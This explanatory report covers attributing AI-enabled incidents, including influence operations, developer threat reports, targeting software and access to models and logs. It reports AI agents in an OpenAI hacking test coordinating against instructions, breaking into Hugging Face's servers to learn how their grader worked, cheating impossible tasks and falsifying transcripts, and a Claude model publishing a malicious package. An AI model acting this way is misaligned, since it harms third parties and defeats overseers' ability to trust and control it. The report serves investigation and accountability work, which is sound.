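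Investigators can more easily identify who used a phone-hacking tool when the tool requires physical possession of the phone. *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist* (Krapiva and Oribhabor, 2026) describes Citizen Lab's evidence that Russian authorities used a Cellebrite tool on the phone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov. Cellebrite's equipment extracts data from a phone that the examiner physically holds, so a record of who had the phone at the time can identify who used it. There is no such record for an attack over the internet.

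A vendor may also rely on other companies. According to a summary on Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* page, an October 2026 report found spyware from the company Candiru on devices at Al Jazeera, which the attackers had delivered through targeted advertisements. The report also names Discover-Tech, a company that helps spyware vendors track and hack devices. Identifying such a supplier is valuable, but it doesn't reveal who chose the journalists as targets.

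### BlackCore and the French elections

Investigators can use the same steps on an influence operation, starting with fake accounts and websites instead of an infected phone. In February 2026, a month before France's municipal elections, four websites appeared that attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise and its candidates. On one, a blog, a supposed former colleague accused the party's candidate in Marseille of rape. Viginum, the French government service that monitors foreign online interference, investigated and published a technical report in June.

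The sites used Cloudflare, a service that hides a website's real address. Viginum found the addresses by using a feature of the publishing software WordPress that can make a site reply directly to an outside request. Two of the sites had the same address. Viginum also studied the accounts that promoted the sites. On 6 March, at least 21 Facebook accounts posted the same link under a candidate's official page between 00:01 and 00:02. This is strong evidence of coordination, and probably of automation, but a short script without AI could have posted the links.

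The evidence supports several different findings:

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Image files with "Gemini_Generated_Image" in their names | Somebody made the images with Google's Gemini | Who wrote the prompts |
| The same author's name in images on three of the sites | One operator or one supplier prepared them | Who that was |
| Hebrew characters in file names, and a TikTok account located in Israel | Somebody linked to Israel took part, or wanted to give that impression | Whom they worked for |
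| Web pages of a firm called BlackCore that offer 1,600 fake profiles | BlackCore sold services like those in the campaign | Whether it ran this one |

Evidence that content was machine-made is the least useful for identifying who was responsible. Even if a perfect detector showed that Gemini had made every image, the operator could still be a foreign company, a rival party or a single voter. Finding Pegasus on a phone suggests a government because few others can buy it, but hundreds of millions of people can use Gemini. The file name would be more useful if Google disclosed which account had made the image.

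Viginum linked the French campaign to BlackCore through web addresses and account behaviour. Some accounts that had promoted the campaign also liked posts by a group of 48 fake profiles that praised Angola's government. One of those profiles, "Carlos Fernandes", had previously been named "Alex Dupuis", and some of the group had commented in French on Angolan government posts. BlackCore had a web page called "angola-plan" about training for the same government. Viginum also found addresses on a server connected with BlackCore's site that led to apparent tools for generating fake profiles and for finding Facebook groups with a language model.

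Each link is open to doubt, but together they make BlackCore a strong suspect. In a heading, Viginum calls an Israeli company "probably" the source of the campaigns, but in the text below it says it can't determine the company's identity and exact role with sufficient confidence. The text is safer to rely on. Viginum also says it has nothing to identify whoever commissioned the work. Reuters could not establish who was behind BlackCore or find the firm in Israel's company records, according to The Jerusalem Post.

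### What Citizen Lab added

Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) focuses on Angola, where the researchers could compare an internal report with what was online. Antipov's Russian-language summary, *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис* (2026), says that BlackCore apparently ran a course for Angolan government employees that began on 19 January 2026 and lasted more than 14 weeks. The trainees launched real campaigns, including one built around an invented news page called Agita News.

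A spreadsheet called "FB Activity" listed the posts, the groups where operators should share them, and the fake person assigned to each. Citizen Lab could confirm with high confidence that two of the five named people were fabricated. It judged that AI had probably generated some of the profile pictures. One Agita News post had almost 200,000 views.

The spreadsheet is much stronger evidence than the pictures because it links specific posts and fake personas to a plan, and an outsider can check whether those posts and personas exist. The researchers could not directly confirm that the course took place or identify BlackCore's staff and the trainees, but they judged that the programme very likely took place because the internal report matched real accounts and pages. This makes an Angolan state body the probable client, but it doesn't show which official approved the course or whether anyone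 senior knew about the fake news page.

BlackCore's sales material is evidence of what it offered, but a company that sells influence has good reason to exaggerate its reach. In France, the campaign got little attention despite the fake accounts.

Meta's data provide a partial check, because Meta can see login and account records that Citizen Lab can't. According to Antipov, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Israeli network that used AI to mass-produce comments suited to each post. But Citizen Lab, not Meta, judged that the network was probably BlackCore's, so Meta's report supports the account of the methods better than the attribution to BlackCore.

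Sometimes the timing of a post is better evidence of who was behind it. Citizen Lab had earlier investigated PRISONBREAK, an AI-enabled operation that aimed to bring down Iran's government. One of its accounts posted a fabricated video of the June 2025 strike on Evin Prison while the attack was apparently still going on. Someone who knew about the strike in advance could have prepared the video much more easily than someone who didn't. After considering alternatives, Citizen Lab judged the best explanation to be that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, ran the operation, but it could not identify the agency.

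### What the developers can see

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about people who misuse their models. They can read the prompts and account records, so they have the evidence that Viginum lacked when it found Gemini's name in a file. Outsiders have to take much of that evidence on trust.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a group of ChatGPT accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The operators wrote prompts in Russian, asked ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian, and used VPNs to hide their location. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia".

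Outsiders can check much of this. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the site linked to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, which anyone can compare with the originals. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance the "traffic-light coalition", and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so the author probably translated from Russian or a related language.

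These checks show that the institute was deceptive and that somebody who wrote a Slavic language probably worked on it, but not that the people with the ChatGPT accounts were in Russia. That finding depends on the prompts and connection records, which OpenAI describes but does not publish. Outsiders also can't confirm that ChatGPT wrote the social media posts but not the articles on the website. OpenAI acknowledges that it could not determine how the operators were connected with a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. It also names no Russian agency or client.

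Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation, labelled GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attackers used Claude to build phishing sites, sort stolen data and rewrite malware whenever security software detected it. They also took over systems that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that could infect their devices.

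Anthropic writes that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It adds that one operator spoke Russian, used the name "JackPoterz", and chose methods and targets typical of Russian state espionage. "Consistent with" is a modest claim, since some of those clues might also fit a Russian-speaking contractor or an imitator, though the range of military and diplomatic targets makes a financially motivated criminal less likely.

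Microsoft had published a report in July on the same hotel Wi-Fi technique. If Microsoft learned of the attacks from its own customers' systems, its report independently supports the claim that they happened. It is weaker support for attributing them to Midnight Blizzard, because Anthropic's attribution refers to public reporting and may partly repeat a judgment already made there. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of its conclusion came from its own records.

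### How far outsiders can test the developers' findings

Organisations that suspect an attack can search their own logs for the technical indicators that Anthropic publishes, such as servers and malicious files. A match would support Anthropic's account of the operation but wouldn't show that Claude had helped, because the malware reaches a victim in the same form whether a person or a model wrote it.

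Companies can also compare their findings. ADF Magazine reports OpenAI's February 2026 findings about a Russian-linked operation in sub-Saharan Africa alongside a Meta report from March. Meta had removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages that originated in Russia and targeted countries including Angola, Ghana and Kenya. If both companies found the same operation, OpenAI's prompts and Meta's account records would support each other, but the similar region and origin aren't enough to establish that they did.

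Even a developer can misidentify a user. Anthropic reports that criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account records would have pointed to the victim of the theft. Anthropic also warns that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals much about who carried it out, since AI lets one person do work that used to need a skilled team. Investigators have often treated sophistication as a sign of state involvement, and older attributions that rely on it deserve less weight if the attackers may have used AI.

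The developer may also have a stake in the result. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posted complaints about data centres raising electricity prices. OpenAI benefits when new data centres face less opposition. The report fairly describes the operators as exploiting existing public concerns and having little effect. But a reader could easily conclude that opposition to data centres is a foreign campaign, when the evidence concerns a small number of fake accounts.

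OpenAI also describes a campaign against itself in the same report. Fake accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, which the company says was entirely false. None of the accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company attributed them from their public behaviour, mainly that they had reposted and amplified another group's posts. Outsiders could in principle have repeated that work, but X has apparently suspended the accounts that OpenAI compared, so an independent archive of the posts would have been valuable.

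No outside group seems to have published a review of the prompts and account records behind either the Burke Institute case or GTG-20006. METR and Redwood Research read OpenAI's transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion, and a comparable group could read a sample of the prompts in a misuse case without publishing the users' identities. Until that happens, readers can reasonably trust the parts they can check and treat the rest as a well-informed source's unverified account.

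### Weapons, targets and software

In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare*, Iain Overton advises reporters to trace the chain backwards from the harm to the systems and contracts that made it possible. He cites Amnesty's work in Sudan, where bomb fragments helped to identify guided weapons from China. Amnesty concluded that the weapons had almost certainly come through the United Arab Emirates, which adds a supplier to the parties involved.

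The best-documented dispute about AI and targeting concerns Gaza. On 10 and 22 October 2023, air strikes hit two family homes in Deir al-Balah and killed 43 civilians. Amnesty's specialists recognised parts of a JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, in photographs of metal fragments from the rubble. A code stamped on the fragments indicated that Boeing had made them. Satellite images confirmed the destruction, and survivors described the strikes. Since only Israel was bombing Gaza from the air, Amnesty could identify the armed force responsible as well as the weapon and its maker.

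The investigation could not establish why the air force had chosen those houses. An intelligence officer might have picked one after intercepting a call, an informer might have supplied the address, or software might have put a resident on a target list. The bomb, the crater and the fragments would be the same in each case. A longer record of strikes wouldn't settle the question either, because a pattern of night strikes on family homes could result from software that tracks people to their homes or from a policy that officers carried out by hand.

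Insiders supplied the information about software. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew that roughly 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone listed, so this figure is not a count of wrongful deaths.

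The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. But a colonel in Israel's signals-intelligence unit had described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group from what the unit knew about existing ones. The colonel was speaking at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, before the war, and said that people made the decisions. The talk makes it unlikely that the officers made the technology up, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the results in October 2023.

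There is good evidence that Israel had such software, and there is credible, though anonymous, testimony about how officers used it. Neither links Lavender to the strikes on the two homes in Deir al-Balah. To establish that link, an investigator would need the target file for each strike, including the time and source of the recommendation, the reviewer's name and the commander's approval. A leaked list of names would also help, but a person on it could still die in a strike that officers had planned for another reason.

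The accounts that attribute the strike on the school in Minab to people and the one that attributes it to AI may both be right. Software could have presented an outdated record of the building as current, and an officer could have approved the strike without checking the record. The Pentagon's unreleased review might show what the software displayed and who relied on it, but someone else could have approved the strike.

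## Getting access to models, logs and staff

Outsiders can't read the prompts behind the Burke Institute accounts or the training records of the agents on the German wiki, both of which OpenAI holds. Investigators who want to explain an incident as well as attribute it need more than public traces. They can query the model, use the law to obtain records, or persuade the company to give them access.

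| Access | What investigators get | What it can establish | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public traces | Page edits, archived requests, posts, files | That something happened, when, and sometimes who operated the system | Why the system did it |
| Query access | Answers from a model that is still running | What the model can do, how often, and some of what its developer fed it | What it did in a particular past session |
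| Records obtained by law | Code, data or test results that a body had to hand over | How a system works and what it does with a given input | Whatever nobody recorded or the law exempts |
| On-premises access | Internal logs, the model's written reasoning, conversations with staff | What happened during a session, and the likeliest reasons | Whatever the agreed scope leaves out |

More access doesn't always mean better evidence. Investigators who visit a company's offices usually have to accept its terms, which they don't have to do when they read a public wiki.

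### Questioning the model

Query access can't recover a past session, but two studies used it to learn things about companies' data that the companies had not disclosed.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated which web crawlers supply which chatbots. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten blanks for details such as a home town, and the server filled them with different values for every visitor. They counted each combination of the name the software gave and the network it came from as a separate visitor. After two months, in March and April 2026, they asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated a value that only one crawler had received, its information had come from that crawler, directly or indirectly.

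Chatbots also make things up, so the researchers ignored a crawler if only one of its values turned up. The average site had 592 different visitors, and the smallest pool had 4,761 possible values, so a single value picked at random from that pool would match some visitor's about one time in eight. Two random values would both match the same visitor's only about once in 38,000 tries.

The team found matches for 18 of the 22 chatbots. Ten of the 18 returned content that a search engine's crawler had collected, and six returned content served to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. Perplexity and Qwen both repeated values given to Google's crawler, a connection that had not been public. The crawler's requests came from Google's network, so the chatbots probably got the content from search results and not from an impostor using Google's name. A match therefore shows how the content was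 first collected, but not every company that handled it afterward.

Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from the sites after the researchers took half of them offline and told crawlers to stay away from the rest. An investigator tracing a chatbot's false claim may therefore find that the source page is already gone. The study used only 20 small sites and sent its questions from one American campus, so it probably missed some crawlers. Four chatbots returned nothing useful, but their makers may still collect web pages.

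In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher with which one of the three is affiliated. They had legal copies of 34 books, each partly free to read online. They gave a model four versions of a passage, the original and three paraphrases by another model, and asked it to pick the original. They repeated each question with the versions in all 24 possible orders.

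A model's correct answer is weak evidence that it was trained on the book, because models can often tell human prose from a machine's paraphrase. GPT-4o picked the original 78 percent of the time even for books published after its training data ended. The researchers compared those books with earlier ones. Their score is the chance that a random earlier book has a higher recognition rate than a random later one, so 0.5 means no difference. On paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 0.82, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.54 and the smaller GPT-4o Mini 0.56.

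The result for GPT-4o is good evidence that it was trained on some of the paywalled text, but the sample is small. The team used 26 of the books for that model, two of them only for calibration, which left 19 earlier books and five later ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for its score on the paywalled passages runs from 0.60 to 0.96. It scored 0.64 on the free passages, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.93. The two intervals overlap too much to establish the study's further claim that GPT-4o recognized the paywalled text better than the free text.

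Language and subjects also change over time, which could make earlier books easier to recognise. GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ended at the same time, showed almost no difference between earlier and later books, but it may be a poor check because small models memorise less of their training data. The test also can't show how the text reached OpenAI. It may have come from LibGen, a library of pirated copies that held all the books, or from excerpts that users pasted into ChatGPT. OpenAI's training records could show the source, which further questions to the model wouldn't reveal.

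### Using the law to obtain records

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask public bodies for their records. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, has used them to examine welfare algorithms. *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, published with the magazine WIRED in 2023, examined a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on benefits by their estimated risk of fraud. The city investigated people near the top of the list. The reporters had sent requests to authorities across Europe, and Rotterdam handed over its code and eventually the trained model.

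With the model on their own computers, the reporters could score invented people, change one characteristic at a time and record how the score moved. The same input always gave the same score, so anyone with the model file could repeat the test. Women and people who spoke little Dutch tended to get higher scores. The reporters needed interviews to learn how officials had treated the people the model flagged. Rotterdam had already suspended the system in 2021, after the city's audit office warned of biased results, so the reporting did not end its use, but it let the public see how the system had scored people.

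Freedom-of-information laws bind public bodies, so they rarely apply to private developers. They could still help when an AI agent targets a public institution. The University of New Mexico and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, whose sites agents tried to hack in 2026, are both public and may hold server logs that a journalist could request. Security exemptions would probably cover parts of those logs, and some logs may be deleted before the institution answers.

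Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does reach private companies, but only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has formally designated. It offers two kinds of access:

- Vetted researchers can apply for data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides on the application. This procedure has been open since 29 October 2025.
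- Researchers at non-profit groups can also ask for data that is already publicly visible on a platform, without belonging to a research organisation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers this access.

Both kinds are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, so researchers could study a single incident only as part of that research. They could plausibly use Article 40 to study the sexualised images that Grok produced on X, because X is a designated platform. They couldn't use it to study a coding agent that deleted a customer's database, because the agent isn't part of any platform. A standalone chatbot isn't covered until four months after the Commission designates it, however many users it has. Companies can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets,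 and a developer would probably argue that sharing its model's logs would do so.

The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no right of access. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to provide access to the model, including its source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can alert the Commission to a risk. A human-rights group could send its evidence to the panel or the Commission, but it can't appoint itself as an evaluator or require an inquiry.

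The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That exemption could be important, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What the victim could see

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out an intrusion into the company's servers from start to finish. Hugging Face used its own AI tools to help work out much of what the agents did. But eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined which model powered the agents, or whether they used a company's hosted service or a model that anyone can download.

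In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how it and Hugging Face linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in one of the company's hacking tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response to the attack, and it reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part the next day.

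Hugging Face had a trace that pointed to OpenAI, but a server name in an attack log is ambiguous because an attacker might have broken into OpenAI first and worked from there. The matching credentials were much better evidence, but only someone with both companies' private records could have compared them. An outsider in mid-July would have had little more than the victim's account.

### Six days at OpenAI

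OpenAI then let outsiders examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and, on contract, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but after they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time.

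METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the inquiry. Six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how the company had responded.

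OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. When it did, OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording that told readers so. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers can learn whether the investigators thought the missing material mattered, even though they can't see it. Even so, OpenAI allowed the public version to quote only 30 of the more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning that METR had quoted in its private report to OpenAI. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.

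The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board that the agents had improvised. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Searching for board use is better for studying motives because it also finds agents that used the board but never joined the attack.

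METR reports these main findings:

- About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.
- Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's usual safeguards.
- Of the 533 agents that were already using the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. Their reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task.
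- About 7 percent of the transcripts contain actions or results that the agents had falsified.

The investigators also offer an explanation for the attack that they couldn't have found in server logs. The agents were taking a hacking test in which perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible as set. Many tried to cheat, and they believed an automatic grader would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so much of the attack seems to have resulted from a false belief about the test.

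OpenAI's report puts more weight on the agents' idea that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Both motives could have been present among 700 agents, but METR's account fits the evidence better because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

The falsified transcripts show that internal logs are not conclusive, because the agents had altered part of the evidence about themselves. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but it says more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. Records on a third party's server are therefore still valuable to investigators who can read the developer's logs.

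### Errors of the AI analysts

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports that the agents made several mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

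The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

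The investigators examined the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and was therefore one of the models under suspicion. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Checking its work with another developer's model would have been sensible. OpenAI would have had to share its transcripts with a competitor or run a downloadable model on its own machines, and the second option seems feasible.

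METR tested part of the work without relying on the analysts' judgment. The team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had posted each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts held a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. These checks make the counts fairly reliable, but the descriptions of motives are less so because they depend more on which passages the analysts chose to show.

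METR also acknowledges that it relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete apart from technical losses, although it noticed no redactions. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter the board. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter it but can't rule it out.

### What the agreed scope left out

The period METR examined began on 26 June, four days after the agents' main run of posts on the German wiki ended. OpenAI says it chose that date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems. METR notes that OpenAI's researchers told it about improvised message boards dating back to at least May, and OpenAI's report describes one inside the company that month. Neither report explicitly mentions the wiki activity. Four outsiders with no access published an account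 of it nine days after METR's report.

The wiki researchers and METR found different things because they had different kinds of access. METR could read the agents' reasoning, but only within the period OpenAI had set. The wiki researchers could choose any period and any site, but they had only public records. Investigators who negotiate access should therefore keep searching public records during the visit, and ask for the right to extend the scope if they find something outside it.

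### When the explanation changes

A developer can read all its own records and still change its mind about what caused an incident. Anthropic first blamed the incidents in its hacking tests on the set-up, then on the models' reasoning. The models had been told that they had no internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that in one incident a model published a malicious software package, which was then installed on 15 computers.

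The change did not affect the attribution, because a Claude model published the package whether it sincerely took the exercise for a simulation or found a convenient reason to think so. The later account calls the second possibility "biased reasoning", meaning selectively interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and calls persisting despite likely harm "recklessness". Lemieux and Abouzeid use both terms for patterns of behaviour, and sensibly don't infer a lasting trait from four incidents.

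A model's written reasoning can be unreliable, so an experiment would test the two explanations better than further reading of the transcripts. Anthropic could give the model the same exercise in a sealed copy of the environment and vary how clearly the evidence shows that the other computers are real. If the model stops once the evidence is clear, the faulty set-up explains most of what happened. If it keeps finding reasons to continue, the September account is more convincing.

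### What developers should keep

Such an experiment is possible only if the developer has kept the right material. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what should go into every incident report and what developers should store in case an investigator asks. The report would give the exact version of the model and the system around it, the settings that aren't sensitive, the tools that the agent used, and a redacted log. Developers and the companies that deploy their models would keep much more:

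- every input and output of the model and of the software around it, such as filters, with times and anonymised identifiers for the user and session
- a record of changes to the training data, the training methods and the surrounding code for each new version
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, for instance what was in a shopping cart, together with any errors
- a secure way for investigators to work with the same version of the model, on site or through a special connection.

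Complete logs contain people's private conversations, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a standard period, which companies would extend when an investigation begins. Companies would also keep logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, and the paper suggests limiting who can get one. In the earlier example of the veterinary clinic, such an agreement could leave the insurer's own records as the only evidence of what the agent had read.

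METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct the order of events and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR also couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The shutdown was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company's systems, but it ruled out the controlled comparison that could have tested METR's explanation.

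The framework is a set of recommendations and gives outsiders no right of access. For now, a human-rights group can use it as a checklist when asking a developer to preserve records. A developer that receives a precise list soon after an incident will find it harder to say later that it didn't know which records to keep.

### Finding the account behind an agent

Outsiders sometimes need only one fact from a developer's logs, namely which account was running an agent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way for the developer to find it without showing its logs to anyone. They call the company that hosts the model the vendor. The method reverses the test with the 20 websites, because the planted signal turns up in the vendor's logs instead of in a chatbot's answer:

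1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal in something that the agent is about to read. It could be an invented reference number in a reply to a scam message.
2. The body notes when the agent read it.
3. It sends the signal and a narrow time window to the vendors that might be hosting the model.
4. Each vendor searches its logs for that period and lists the sessions that contain the signal, with the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend an account, or give the information to the authority.

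An exact string of characters works almost perfectly if it reaches the model unchanged, but software often shortens or rewords text on the way. The researchers therefore also tested signals in the meaning or style of a text, such as a particular mix of mood and topic. When each marked conversation had five of these signals, a search for at least three of them found 96.4 percent of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 percent of the others.

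If a vendor handled 10,000 other conversations in the time window, a search with that error rate would return about 150 unrelated ones along with the right one. A stricter search, which required six of nine signals, would return about 20, but it found only 79 percent of the marked conversations. The authority could also repeat the looser search later with new signals and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, about two unrelated accounts would remain. Chocron and colleagues rightly describe the result as a list for people to review, not as proof.

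The method is much weaker against an operator who tries to defeat it. When the researchers simulated an operator who knew all the possible signals and tried to remove them, the search found only 19 percent of marked conversations but still found 94 percent of marked web pages. The tests used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and 15 purpose-built hacking exercises. No vendor has reported results from its live logs, where ordinary conversations may be more varied than the synthetic ones.

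A human-rights group could send requests directly only if vendors accepted it as an authorised body, so it would probably have to go through a body they already accept. The agent must also still be active, which rules out most incidents that investigators hear about afterwards. Hugging Face, for example, could have used the method only in the short time between noticing the agents and shutting them out on 13 July. If an agent runs on the operator's own computers, there is no vendor log to search. A match identifies an account, not the person using it, and someone may have stolen the account's key.

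Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest, which is reasonable when the suspect is one customer among millions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so it would have had to include its internal tests in the search and then report a match against itself.

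## Independence and funding

METR investigated OpenAI without payment, but on terms that OpenAI had helped to set. Whether that makes the inquiry independent depends on what the word covers, so it helps to divide independence into questions that readers can check:

- Who pays the investigators, and how much of their income comes from one source?
- Who chooses what they investigate?
- Who can change, delay or block the report?
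- Who holds the evidence?
- Where did the investigators work before, and where might they work next?

An organisation can do well on one test of independence and badly on another. The four people who traced the agents on the German wiki didn't need permission to publish, but the public knows little about who funds them. METR names many of its donors but depended on OpenAI for nearly all its evidence.

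### Six organisations

Bellingcat publishes its donor rules in *Fundraising & Gift Acceptance* (2025) and its finances in *Consolidated Annual Accounts 2024* (2025). METR lists donors on its website, and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives figures from METR's 2024 tax filing. The data site Siviq reproduces Transluce's first filing, which covers 29 May to 31 December 2024. Apollo Research, the commercial example, tests AI models for paying clients and explains its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

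| Organisation | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who can change or delay the report | Who holds the evidence | Where staff come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingcat | Foundations, individuals and training fees; at most 15% of the budget from one funder | Its own teams, though a donor can fund a theme | No funder, under its policy | Mostly public sources, with copies at partner archives | Newsrooms and its volunteer community |
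| Citizen Lab | Mainly foundations, including a $1 million MacArthur award in 2014 | Its researchers, often after a victim asks for help | Victims can withhold details about themselves | Victims, with forensic copies at the lab | Universities and security research |
| METR | Donations of $13.6 million in 2024; no money from AI companies, but free use of their models | METR and OpenAI jointly, in the Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI, for non-public information | OpenAI | AI research; its founder used to work at OpenAI |
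| Transluce | Donations of $6.87 million in seven months of 2024 | Its staff and volunteers | No company, when it works from public records | Public archives and scanning services | Mainly university AI research |
| Nightingale Collective | Unclear | Its researchers | Nobody outside the group | The wiki, plus the group's published copy | AI-safety research, including METR |
| Apollo Research | Clients, generally at market rates | Presumably each contract | Presumably each contract | Usually the client | AI research; anyone with a financial interest in a client steps aside |

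Transluce's filing withholds its donors' names, but US charities also report how much large private donors gave above a threshold of 2 percent of the charity's total support. For Transluce, the threshold was about $138,100 and the excess was $161,901, exactly what a single gift of $300,000 would produce. If the other $6.57 million came from private donors who each stayed under the threshold, there must have been at least 48 of them. It more likely came through other public charities, whose gifts don't count towards the excess. Such charities often pass on money from someone else, so even their names might not show where it originated.

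METR's filing shows how small the field is. One of METR's unpaid directors in 2024 was Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, another non-profit that tests AI models. If FAR.AI endorsed a METR report, readers should know about that connection before counting the endorsement as a second opinion.

Apollo refuses work if its pay depends on the result, and it accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules remove the most obvious incentive to favour a client. But Apollo, which announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, still needs clients, and one who dislikes a report can hire someone else next time.

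### Government and foundation money

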